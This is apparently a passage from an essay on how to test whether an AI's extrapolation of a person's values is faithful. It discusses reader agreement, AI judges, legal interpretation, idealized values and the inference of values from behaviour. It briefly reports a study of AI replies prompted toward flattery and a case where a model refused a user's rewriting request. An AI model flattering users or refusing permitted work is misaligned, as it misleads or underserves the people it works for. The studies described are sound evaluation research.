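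Counting only acceptance and rejection also ignores how serious a disagreement is. Two readers disagree more if one marks a claim as implied and the other marks it as contradicted than if the other marks it as compatible but added. A weighted kappa accounts for this. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for three or more readers.

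A single figure for the whole list can still mislead. If all 20 disputed claims in the table concern crime, the readers agree about everything else. They could then trust the extrapolation's account of how Mara treats smokers and drinkers, but her view of offenders would still be in dispute.

### Picking out the real Dennett

Another way to use readers is to have them pick out the person's own words from imitations. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, did this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on his writings, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, they collected four answers from the model, without choosing the best ones, and asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

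The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, while ordinary research participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's own.

Still, the experts did much better than chance. They chose a machine answer 49% of the time, but each question had four machine answers, so the average machine answer got about 12% of the choices and Dennett's got about four times as many. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* acknowledges that some of that success may have come from surface clues rather than from what the answers said.

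If a model passed such a test completely, people familiar with an author's work couldn't tell its answers from the author's. That would be impressive, because experts know an author's positions as well as the style, and would probably notice an answer that contradicted a well-known view. But it would not show that the answers follow from what the author wrote. A vague answer can pass, and so can a plausible but invented position on a question the author never addressed.

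A faithful answer can also fail this test. Dennett may have used a new argument when he replied, and an expert who relied on his books would then have found the model's answer more typical of him. Similarly, Suchecki and Florès found that models' survey answers matched people's profiles more closely than the people's own answers did.

For Mara, the two questions could easily have different answers. Suppose she once wrote in a private note that a man who beat his wife should wait longer for a kidney. Someone who had read only her statement might say the note couldn't be hers. They would be wrong about who wrote it, but might well be right that it doesn't follow from the statement.

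Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, gives a rough idea of how much the choice of question can matter. The study used 720 AI replies, half of them written under prompts meant to induce bad behaviour such as flattery, and only 61% of that half showed the behaviour. A small purpose-built model giving graded scores was better than a large general model giving yes-or-no verdicts at telling which replies came from such prompts, but worse at telling which replies showed the behaviour. When both models answered in the same format, they were about equally good at spotting the prompts, and the large one was clearly better at spotting the behaviour. Another AI model had decided which replies showed the behaviour, so the large model's lead there may partly reflect agreement between AI models.

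### AI models as readers

Checking 100 claims against the source is slow, and an investigator may be tempted to give the work to AI models. Zhang and colleagues did something similar, using Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. They gave each judge the full text of OpenAI's specification, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response. Each judge reasoned about possible violations and then labeled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

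Over 5,000 responses, Claude and o3 agreed 68% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72%, and o3 and Gemini 77%. The judges objected to about 40% of the responses on average, so two judges objecting at random at that rate would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. But Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more about ordinary requests.

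Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 accepted the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude objected that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both judges could see what was missing, but the specification didn't make clear whether an omission can be inaccurate.

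Another user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that allows the assistant to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude disapproved, citing a passage that allows the assistant to transform text the user provides. So requiring readers to cite a passage shows where they disagree, but doesn't settle the matter when each can cite one.

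Shorter rules can be even harder to apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%.

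These figures sound worse than they are, because with five judges a single dissenter breaks a consensus. If each judge independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time, all five would agree on it in only about half of cases (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The models were also fairly small and are now old. But the same models judged every rule, and some rules produced far more dissent than others, so much of the difference must come from the rules.

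People may disagree with AI models even when the models agree with each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had an AI judge and 51 people rate the values expressed in the same advice on a six-point scale. They rated six values for each piece of advice, giving 3,060 pairs of ratings. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the people's was 0.48. Three of the six values were relevant to the situation and three were not, so part of that correlation could have come from just distinguishing relevant values from irrelevant ones. An investigator needs to make finer distinctions than that to decide whether Mara's statement covers violent crime.

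People noticed a slight difference when the researchers steered the advice towards particular values. Their average rating for those values rose from 4.44 to 4.62, while their ratings for the other values hardly changed.

The human readers were not a very reliable standard either. In a separate study, 52 people rated how well the reasoning in such advice supported its recommendation. The weighted kappa was only 0.10 between two people, and 0.21 between the AI judge and a person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat this as evidence in favour of the judge, and it suggests that the judge is about as good as another human reader. But when people's ratings agree so little, even an excellent judge can't agree with them closely. This study concerned logical quality, and people may agree more about what a statement implies. An investigator should find out how closely human readers agree about Mara before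 using them to check an AI judge.

### Reading by wording and by purpose

Two careful readers could agree on nearly every claim about Mara and still disagree about crime. The first argues that how people have lived ordinarily includes what they have done to others. Mara made no exception, so a violent offender has the same protection as a smoker, and A is implied. The second considers the clause's purpose. People who worry about patients losing a place because of how they have lived are usually thinking of people blamed for their own illness, such as drinkers. If that was Mara's concern, the clause doesn't cover assault, and A is compatible but added.

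Lawyers have long argued about this. Textualists hold that a court should follow the meaning of a law's words, while purposivists hold that it should follow the law's purpose. Judges in the United States often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand the words. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a hearing that polling 100 ordinary English speakers might be the most useful way to settle such questions.

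Researchers have run something like that poll on insurance policies. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, used answers from more than 1,300 Americans about 138 imaginary claims, with around 30 answers for each. In one, Belinda's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. 17% of people said the policy covered her. Most seem to have gone by the wording, since paint is not water. Someone reading by purpose could argue that the policy exists to protect people from leaks, and this was a leak. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying Belinda, though we can't tell from its answer whether it reasoned this way.

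Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about every claim in nine ways, for example with "yes or no" changed to "no or yes", or with the question in the negative. All nine versions produced the same verdict in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and claim. Some versions were hard to follow, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, and GPT-4 was consistent on at least eight of the nine for about half of the claims. GPT-4 also came closest to the human majority, matching it on 83% of the claims with the help of a cut-off that the researchers had set using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority on 61%. The models were small or old, so newer ones may do better. But it would be sensible to ask some readers whether Mara's statement rules out counting a record, and others whether it leaves room for it.

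A poll suits Belinda's insurance policy better than Mara's statement. Belinda and her insurer both signed the policy, so neither can hold the other to a private meaning. If a hospital has adopted Mara's statement as its rule, ordinary meaning is the right standard for it too. But if the statement is only evidence of what she values, what she meant by "how they have lived" matters more than what most people would mean by it.

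Reading by purpose is also difficult, because Mara never said what the clause was for. She may have wanted to stop doctors from blaming patients for their illnesses, or from judging patients' characters at all. In the second case, the clause covers crime after all. A reader who relies on a purpose therefore adds a claim about Mara, which other readers should check against the text like any other.

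He et al. tested whether telling AI judges how to read a rule makes them more consistent. For the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, they gave the judges one of 12 instructions based on legal practice, such as to read the rule narrowly or broadly. Disagreement on all five rules was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions improved agreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

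Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though for a few rules most of them leaned towards a narrow reading. He et al. treat narrow reading as the counterpart of textualism and broad reading as the counterpart of purposivism. Mara's clause doesn't fit that pairing, because its wording covers every way of living and the purpose the second reader suggests would narrow it. So an investigator can't assume that readers told to "read narrowly" will follow the wording.

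Agreement that comes from an instruction also doesn't show that the instruction was right. If the investigator tells readers to follow the wording, most will probably find A in Mara's statement, but if the investigator tells them to assume that the clause is about blame for illness, most probably won't. The investigator would learn more by asking each reader for two verdicts, one on the wording alone and one on the purpose, with the purpose written down. If both imply A, the case for it is strong. If only the wording implies it, anyone who reports A as Mara's view should say so.

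### Who fills the gaps

A short statement leaves most questions for readers to settle. A reader who thinks violent offenders deserve less may find it obvious that Mara meant to exclude them from her clause, while one who thinks hospitals should never punish anyone may find it just as obvious that she meant to include them. Both may cite the same words and sincerely believe the answer came from Mara. If so, the test measures the readers' values as well as hers.

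The usual reply is that disagreement shows where the gaps are. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about specifications. They compared requests that drew very different responses from five OpenAI models with requests that drew similar ones. All five responses failed the compliance check for 9.7% of the most divisive requests, but for only 0.7% of the least divisive. When very different responses all fail, the text probably conflicts with itself and no response could have satisfied it. Some of the examples fit this explanation. One principle required the models to assume that users have good intentions while others required them to avoid harm, so both helping and refusing could break a rule. This is useful evidence for the reply, although the AI judges that decided which responses failed agreed only moderately with one another.

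To find the gaps in Mara's statement, an investigator needs a measure of disagreement for each claim, which kappa doesn't provide. He and colleagues use entropy. If a share p of the readers accept a claim and the rest reject it, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With five readers, entropy is 0 when they all agree, about 0.72 bits when one dissents, and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Sorting the claims by entropy would put the ones about crime near the top and the one about smokers near the bottom.

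But low entropy doesn't prove there is no gap. Five readers who all think hospitals should ignore crime may all find A in the statement because they share an assumption that isn't in it. Recruiting readers with opposing views makes this easier to detect. After they have given their verdicts, the investigator asks for their own views on criminal records. Suppose 20 would ignore a record and 20 would count it. If 17 of the first group and 7 of the second say Mara's statement implies A, their own views are probably affecting how they read it. If the numbers are 15 and 14, their views seem to make little difference, though something else they have in common still could.

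Once readers have found a gap, someone might rewrite the text to close it. He and colleagues do this with AI rules, revising the wording until readers who use different approaches agree more often. That is reasonable for a rule whose authors can adopt the new version. But if the investigator changes Mara's clause to "how they have treated their own health", readers will agree about a sentence she didn't write. Only Mara can make that change. If nobody can ask her, a three-to-two vote for A is evidence about the five readers, and the investigator should report that her statement doesn't settle the question.

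## The view that there may be no single extrapolation to be faithful to

When readers disagree about Mara's statement, her values may not settle what her words leave open. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that a person's values always do. Mara could reflect in many reasonable ways, and if some would lead her to A and others to B, there may be no fact about her that makes either one the faithful extrapolation. Asking her more questions would help only if there were such a fact to find.

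### Many ways to idealise a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) sets out this doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would value it after some kind of idealisation, such as learning all the facts or shedding biases. The "because" means that an ideal Mara's attitude makes it true that a conviction should count a certain amount, at least for Mara, so she isn't discovering a fact that was already settled.

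Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its code. They could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and check afterwards that the slot was unchanged. They wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to learn its values, because they could read the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, principles and habits, which idealising is supposed to turn into coherent values. So an investigator can't pick the right procedure by checking that it preserves Mara's coherent values, since she has none until some procedure produces them.

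Some procedures, such as a blow to the head, are clearly bad, but others are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may call its effect brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading the book. Anyone extrapolating that altruist's values has to decide whether the ideal version of the altruist has read the novel.

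Assuming that a person's ideal self knows everything works well for factual mistakes like Fred's about the diamond, but it may not decide Mara's case, because her conflict doesn't seem to rest on a factual mistake. If she can't work out from the facts she has now how much past violence should matter, it isn't clear why having all the facts would help. She would still have to weigh a simple principle against a strong reaction to a case. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories by pointing to how often simple theories turn out to be true, but if Mara's reflection is what makes the answer correct, she has no independent answers to check her method against.

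The order in which Mara learns things could matter too. Suppose she is 50% confident that a criminal record should count at all. A memoir by a victim of assault would move her confidence halfway from its current level to 100%, and a book about prisoners' childhoods would move it halfway from its current level to 0%.

- Memoir first: 50% → 75% → 37.5%
- Prison book first: 50% → 25% → 62.5%

She reads the same two books in either order, but ends up leaning towards A in one case and B in the other. Rereading wouldn't settle it, because if she kept alternating between the books she would end up swinging between about 33% and 67%. If the books were factual evidence, this would be a bias towards whatever she read last, since an ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion in any order. To call it a bias in the case of values, we would need some reason to say what the unbiased response to a memoir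 is.

Mara's own standards may not settle how she should reflect, because she may be torn about those as well, for instance about whether to think the question through calmly at home or go to a ward and meet the patients. Carlsmith also asks why her attitudes about reflection should overrule her attitudes about kidneys, when both are hers. People sometimes reject a method of thinking because of where it leads, and they couldn't do that if their current preferences about methods always took priority.

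The remaining option is to use whatever method an ideal Mara would choose, which is circular. A brainwashed Mara might well approve of the brainwashing, so approval after the fact is too easy to get. Adding more checks doesn't help much. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, and then wonders why there aren't a hundred.

Carlsmith still sees a point in reflection. He thinks that people must make some choices that create their values, and that they can treat their possible ideal selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could reject that self's authority. This goes further than saying that reflection has several possible endings, because even if every route led Mara to B, she could learn this and still decide against B.

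### Whether one person could take it all in

Carlsmith's worry about full information has older versions in the debate over well-being. The theories at issue, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, hold that a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself if she fully grasped, in thought and imagination, her circumstances and the lives open to her. Railton's account, with its imagined adviser A+, is one of these theories.

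In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and a description may not convey that. The adviser could live them one after the other, but the earlier life would change how the later one feels. Someone who has lived in a big city can't then find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community knowing nothing else. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but nobody knows how a person would react to so many memories at once, or why that reaction should carry any authority. Sobel also suggests that the limits that full information removes are part of what lets us value things as we do.

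Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that one person may not be able to appreciate every kind of life, because the traits needed to appreciate one may prevent her from appreciating another. A version of her that had changed enough to appreciate them all might be so different that its judgments had no authority for her. Rosati adds that full information theories identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among her motives. In Mara's case, that would let an extrapolator include a wish to be less punitive, if she has one. But the wish would be one more thing for her to weigh, and it wouldn't settle how much weight it gets.

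These arguments concern what is good for a person, so they apply less directly to Mara, who can form a view about allocating kidneys without living every patient's life. They are much stronger against claims about what she would think if she understood everything than against claims about what she would think after a week. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also keeps Railton's adviser closer to the actual person. He argues that my informed self can reasonably want me to want something only if it could reliably convey the information that would make the desire rational for me. On this view, an ideal Mara who concluded B for reasons that today's Mara could never follow couldn't recommend B to her.

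### Why reflection should have authority

Even if Mara could take everything in, we can ask why her informed attitudes should count for more than her present ones. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares this with charging a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because a charged watch better tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and we would not have that reason to charge it. Similarly, informing Mara makes sense if she is trying to find an independent truth about who should get a kidney. But if her attitudes make the answer correct, we lose that reason for preferring her informed ones.

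Sobel replied that subjectivists can give a reason of their own for idealising. One of his examples is a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She presumably wants a happy marriage, so the information helps her get what she already cares about. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealisation can serve different purposes. He agrees that subjectivists must idealise, but not in the way most of them suppose.

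When testing an extrapolation, the reason for idealising a person limits how far to idealise them. If Mara counts patients' criminal convictions against them because she wrongly believes that their transplants fail more often, correcting her serves something she cares about. Making her calmer, more imaginative or more consistent needs a separate justification. The easiest justification to defend is that Mara herself trusts judgments made in that state, which she could tell the investigator before anyone knows what those judgments will be.

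### Preferences that people construct when asked

Experiments have led some psychologists to a similar doubt. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet, then put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Their explanation was that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws it to the chances of winning.

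They also argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever method suits the question. People don't construct every preference, since most people already know whether they like coffee. Construction is more likely when a choice is unfamiliar or sets two important things against each other, and both are true of choosing between kidney patients.

Constructed preferences differ from noisy ones. If Mara's answers are only noisy, each one is a fixed value v plus a random error e:

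answer = v + e

Asking often enough averages the error away. If she constructs her answers, the value itself depends on the method m that the question leads her to use:

answer = v(m) + e

Averaging still removes the error, but leaves a different value for each method. Suppose the investigator shows Mara the same close pair many times. When she has to choose, she picks the patient with a clean record 85% of the time. When she has to score each patient's claim out of 100, she gives the sicker patient, who has a conviction, the higher score 85% of the time. If her answers are independent, two answers by the same method agree with probability

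0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75

and two answers by different methods agree with probability

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26.

If noise were the only factor, the two figures would be equal. So a gap between them shows that the method also matters, and repeating the questions will not close it.

Despite the gap between her answers, Mara may have a settled view that scoring distorts, or she may form a view only when she is asked. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler borrowed a joke that illustrates the second possibility, about an umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Mara's answers alone can't show which possibility is true. If she has a reason to distrust one of the methods, for example that scoring made her forget there was only one kidney, it makes sense to treat that method as the source of error. If she trusts both equally, calling either one a distortion is arbitrary. Even if she constructs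 her quick answers when asked, she might settle the question once she sees them side by side.

### Reasons to expect some agreement

Michael Smith was more optimistic about reflection. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people revise their basic desires mainly by asking whether those desires fit together in a way they can justify, and that fully rational people would agree on what to do in any given circumstances. He took some encouragement from moral argument's tendency to produce agreement. A sceptic can reply that people who argue with one another usually share a culture, which might explain their agreement as well as reason does. Smith has since given up part of his account.

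If Smith was right, the one correct result for Mara at the limit of reflection would be the same as everyone else's. A perfect extrapolation would then have no person-specific gain, because the extrapolator could reach it without reading anything she wrote. It would be enough for an investigator if the routes Mara herself might take all led to roughly the same place, even if other people's routes led elsewhere. Carlsmith accepts that they might, but points out that they could agree for a bad reason, for instance if some idea takes over every version of a person who meets it.

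Another reply is that some implications can be settled while others stay open. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are clearly bald. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else, so eating bricks would be a mistake for him. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* makes the same point about humanity. After extrapolation, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but agree on little else.

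A claim about Mara's values is settled if it is true at the end of every acceptable route of reflection from her present values, ruled out if it is false at the end of every such route, and open otherwise. Deciding which routes are acceptable still requires a value judgment, but this definition limits its effect, because two people who disagree about some of the routes may still agree about most of the claims.

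Yudkowsky proposed measuring how open a question is. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, random or too hard to compute, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict themselves. In his example of muddle, someone won't want a banana tomorrow if they get one, but will complain if they don't. Mara's values have spread if she might settle on A or on B. They are muddled if she would object to either policy, complaining that the hospital is punishing people if it counts criminal records and that it is being unfair to victims if it doesn't.

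His definition of spread combines two kinds of uncertainty that a tester should separate. An extrapolator may be unsure where Mara would end up because it has too little information about her, or because her values really could develop in more than one way. More of her judgments would reduce the first kind but not the second. So if the spread stays wide as the extrapolator gets more of them, that is some evidence of the second kind.

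### Testing against a range

If several results are acceptable, an extrapolation is not wrong just because it differs from one of them. The investigator can work out the range of acceptable results and check whether the extrapolation falls inside it.

That means choosing the routes before seeing where they lead, since otherwise it would be easy to drop those that lead to unwelcome conclusions. Mara can approve some of them in advance, such as reading both books or sleeping on the question. The investigator might also exclude methods of persuasion that would work equally well for any conclusion. Carlsmith considers this test but finds it incomplete. It would exclude the way people come to love their home towns, which is much the same wherever they grow up, and it could allow a harmful idea that persuades because of what it says.

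Mara can't try every route herself, because she will have changed after the first. A language model could simulate 40 of them, varying the order of the material, the length of reflection and the arguments. The results might look like this:

| Claim about Mara's values | Routes on which it is true at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Medical need should come first | 40 of 40 | Settled |
| A criminal record should not count (A) | 18 of 40 | Open |
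| A criminal record should count somewhat (B) | 22 of 40 | Open |
| Offenders should never receive kidneys | 0 of 40 | Ruled out |

A and B are inside the range, and the ban is outside it. That fits the source, since the ban contradicts Mara's statement and her choices, in which she sometimes gave the kidney to the violent offender. The table doesn't prove that no acceptable route leads to a ban. If the 40 simulated routes are a random sample, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that they miss a result that occurs on 7% of all routes. The simulations could also reflect the model's tendencies more than Mara's. To check this, the investigator could give the two books to people whose statements and choices resemble hers, in an order decided by coin toss, and see whether the order changes the views they reach.

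A range can also be too wide. If it includes every possible view about criminal records, every extrapolation passes and the test is useless. So the investigator should add some decoy extrapolations and report how many fall outside the range. The investigator should also mark extrapolators down for overconfidence. If A and B are both in the range, "Mara's values imply A" is overconfident because it leaves out B. It would be more faithful to say that her values rule out a ban and leave A and B open.

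How narrow the range needs to be depends on what people will do with it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to require much more certainty before acting in people's name than before holding back. He thought that if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake today. When the answer is too uncertain, he wanted the AI to leave the question pending instead of guessing. A hospital acting for Mara could therefore reject the ban based on this table, but it should not adopt A or B in her name without asking her.

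If it does ask and she decides on B, she may be settling the question for the first time. In that case, an extrapolator that had named B would have predicted her decision correctly without finding a view she already held.

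## Whether an extrapolation can predict well and still be unfaithful

An extrapolator can also predict Mara correctly while misreading a view that she does hold. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model can correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow and still wrongly infer that they value smoking.

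Mara's treatment of violent offenders could be like the smoker's habit if it comes from a prejudice she would disown rather than from a belief that people who attack others deserve less.

### One set of choices, many sets of values

Suppose an investigator scores each patient's medical need from 0 to 10 and finds that Mara chooses as if a violent conviction took 3 points off. If v is the number of points she thinks a conviction should cost, and b is the number that some bias adds, then

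v + b = 3

and many accounts of her fit.

| Account of Mara | v | b |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders deserve less (B) | 3 | 0 |
| A record should not count, but she is prejudiced (A) | 0 | 3 |
| Some of each | 2 | 1 |
| Offenders deserve much less, but she fears seeming harsh | 5 | −2 |

However many pairs she judges, her choices show only the total. When A and B were each used to predict 20 of her hidden judgments, B got 16 right and A got 12, but this comparison relies on the assumption that she chooses according to her values. If we add to A the assumption that a prejudice makes her deduct as many points from offenders as B does, A makes the same predictions as B and also gets 16.

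Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe what a person wants as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, which is what the person does in every situation:

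p(R) = π

They then suppose that an observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do. Even this observer can't work out R. For any R whatsoever, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π, so behaviour alone rules out no set of values. Three extreme accounts of Mara would all predict every choice she makes:

- She has no values, and her planner simply produces these choices.
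- She values exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the option she values least.

Nobody would believe any of these, but her choices can't rule them out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in economics and machine learning, where researchers infer preferences from behaviour and find that several reward functions explain the same choices. Observing someone in more kinds of situation can reduce the ordinary version of the problem, but it doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's version, because their observer has already seen everything.

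The difference between the accounts matters when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past sales are little help in predicting what people would do under a much lower tax. Economists first had to estimate what people want from a car. Similarly, if something removed Mara's prejudice, A implies she would stop passing over offenders, while B implies she would continue.

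### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference fails when the theories are accounts of someone's values. They measure the complexity K of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Anyone who has an account that fits Mara can recover her policy by running the planner on the values, which takes only a little extra code. So

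K(policy) ≤ K(any account that fits) + a small constant.

But each of the three extreme accounts needs little more than the policy itself. The one on which she never errs, for example, takes the policy and adds "whatever she does is what she values". So

K(extreme account) ≤ K(policy) + a small constant.

Together, the two points imply that no sensible account can be much simpler than the extreme ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account will be more complex, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include such details.

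Simplicity also fails to distinguish what Mara wants from its opposite. If we reverse all her values and also reverse her planner, so that it picks whatever the reversed values rank lowest, the program predicts the same behavior and is longer by only about two minus signs.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the right answer has the shortest description. In Mara's case, a preference for simplicity would favour B, which needs only one number, over A, which needs a principle and a prejudice. But it would favour B only because describing a lapse as a value takes less information than describing it as a lapse.

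Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an extrapolator needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and an extrapolator can't get them from observation. People regularly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

### How far modest assumptions help

One reply is that we know quite a lot about human error. Evans and colleagues built an extrapolator that assumes people may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation when a reward is close. In one of their examples, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a donut shop and goes into it instead. Another person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. Both routes suggest that the person prefers the café, although only the second person eats there.

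When an imaginary agent chose donuts two times out of three, the extrapolator assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as random. Evans and colleagues showed the two routes to 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes, so the extrapolator's assumptions were close to those people ordinarily make.

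The same approach might help with Mara. If she asks the hospital to remove criminal records from the files before she reads them, she is doing something like taking the longer route. That would be good evidence for A from her behaviour rather than her statement.

Knowing the type of bias isn't always enough, though. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that give extra weight to immediate rewards, as people seem to. They prove that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their preferences to determine their best course of action.

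Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an extrapolator has to assume. They used simulated agents so they could check the inferred values against the true ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) points out that experimenters who study real people have to infer those people's values too, and could be wrong without finding out.

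Shah and colleagues' agents moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or too confident or cautious about where a move would take them. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for 12 agents in all. Each extrapolator inferred the agents' values from their moves, then predicted what they would do on grids with the same rewards but different walls. The table shows averages over the 12 agents. "Value recovered" is the reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred values, as a share of the maximum.

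| What the extrapolator assumed | Value recovered | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no mistakes | 67.0% | 59% |
| Mistakes are learnable, starting from a nearly perfect agent | 86.4% | 61% |
| Mistakes are learnable from tasks where the agent's values are known | 89.5% | 60% |
| Mistakes are learnable, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 69% |

The extrapolator in the last row predicted the agents' moves best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Its score for value was 2.6% for each of the 12 agents, so the values it inferred apparently depended little on the agent. This is the clearest experimental evidence here that an extrapolator can predict behavior accurately and still infer the wrong values, although it concerns simple simulated agents rather than people.

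The results also support the reply, because one modest assumption raised the value recovered from 2.6% to 86.4%. But that assumption was roughly true of these agents. For Mara, the same assumption is that she mostly chooses in line with her values, which makes b small and so favours B. If we assume instead that a principle she has carefully written down expresses her values, we get A. Both assumptions are modest, but each decides the question the extrapolator was supposed to answer.

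The method in the third row of the table is more promising. The investigator could find a task where Mara's values aren't in dispute, measure her bias there and subtract it. Suppose she reads medical charts and estimates only how urgently each patient needs a kidney. If she rates the same chart 1 point lower when it mentions a violent conviction, that is a mistake by her own standards, because a conviction doesn't make anyone less ill. Subtracting this point leaves v = 2. The calculation assumes her bias is the same in both tasks, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people's biases may well differ between tasks.

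A small error in the estimate of Mara's bias does not always cause a large error in her inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong model of someone's behaviour can, in contrived cases, produce a huge error in the inferred values. But under a condition that holds for many common biases, the expected squared error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that valuing something more never makes a person less likely to choose it. The result also assumes that, given a perfect model of the person, only one set of values would fit their behaviour. It therefore helps an investigator who knows roughly how biased Mara is, but it doesn't help if the investigator can't tell her biases from her values.

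*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, so their mistakes should mostly be shortcuts. This may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail as an assumption. It also suggests a test, which is to see whether a prejudice affects Mara more when she is rushed, as a shortcut should. Armstrong and Mindermann think such a programme would be extremely difficult to carry out in general.

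### Learning what accompanied the value

An extrapolator may also confuse a value with something that merely accompanied it. Suppose every violent offender in Mara's pairs is also unemployed. An extrapolator could learn that she passes over unemployed patients and still predict her choices well. Hiding some of her judgments at random to test the extrapolator on wouldn't expose the mistake, because every violent offender in the hidden pairs would be unemployed too.

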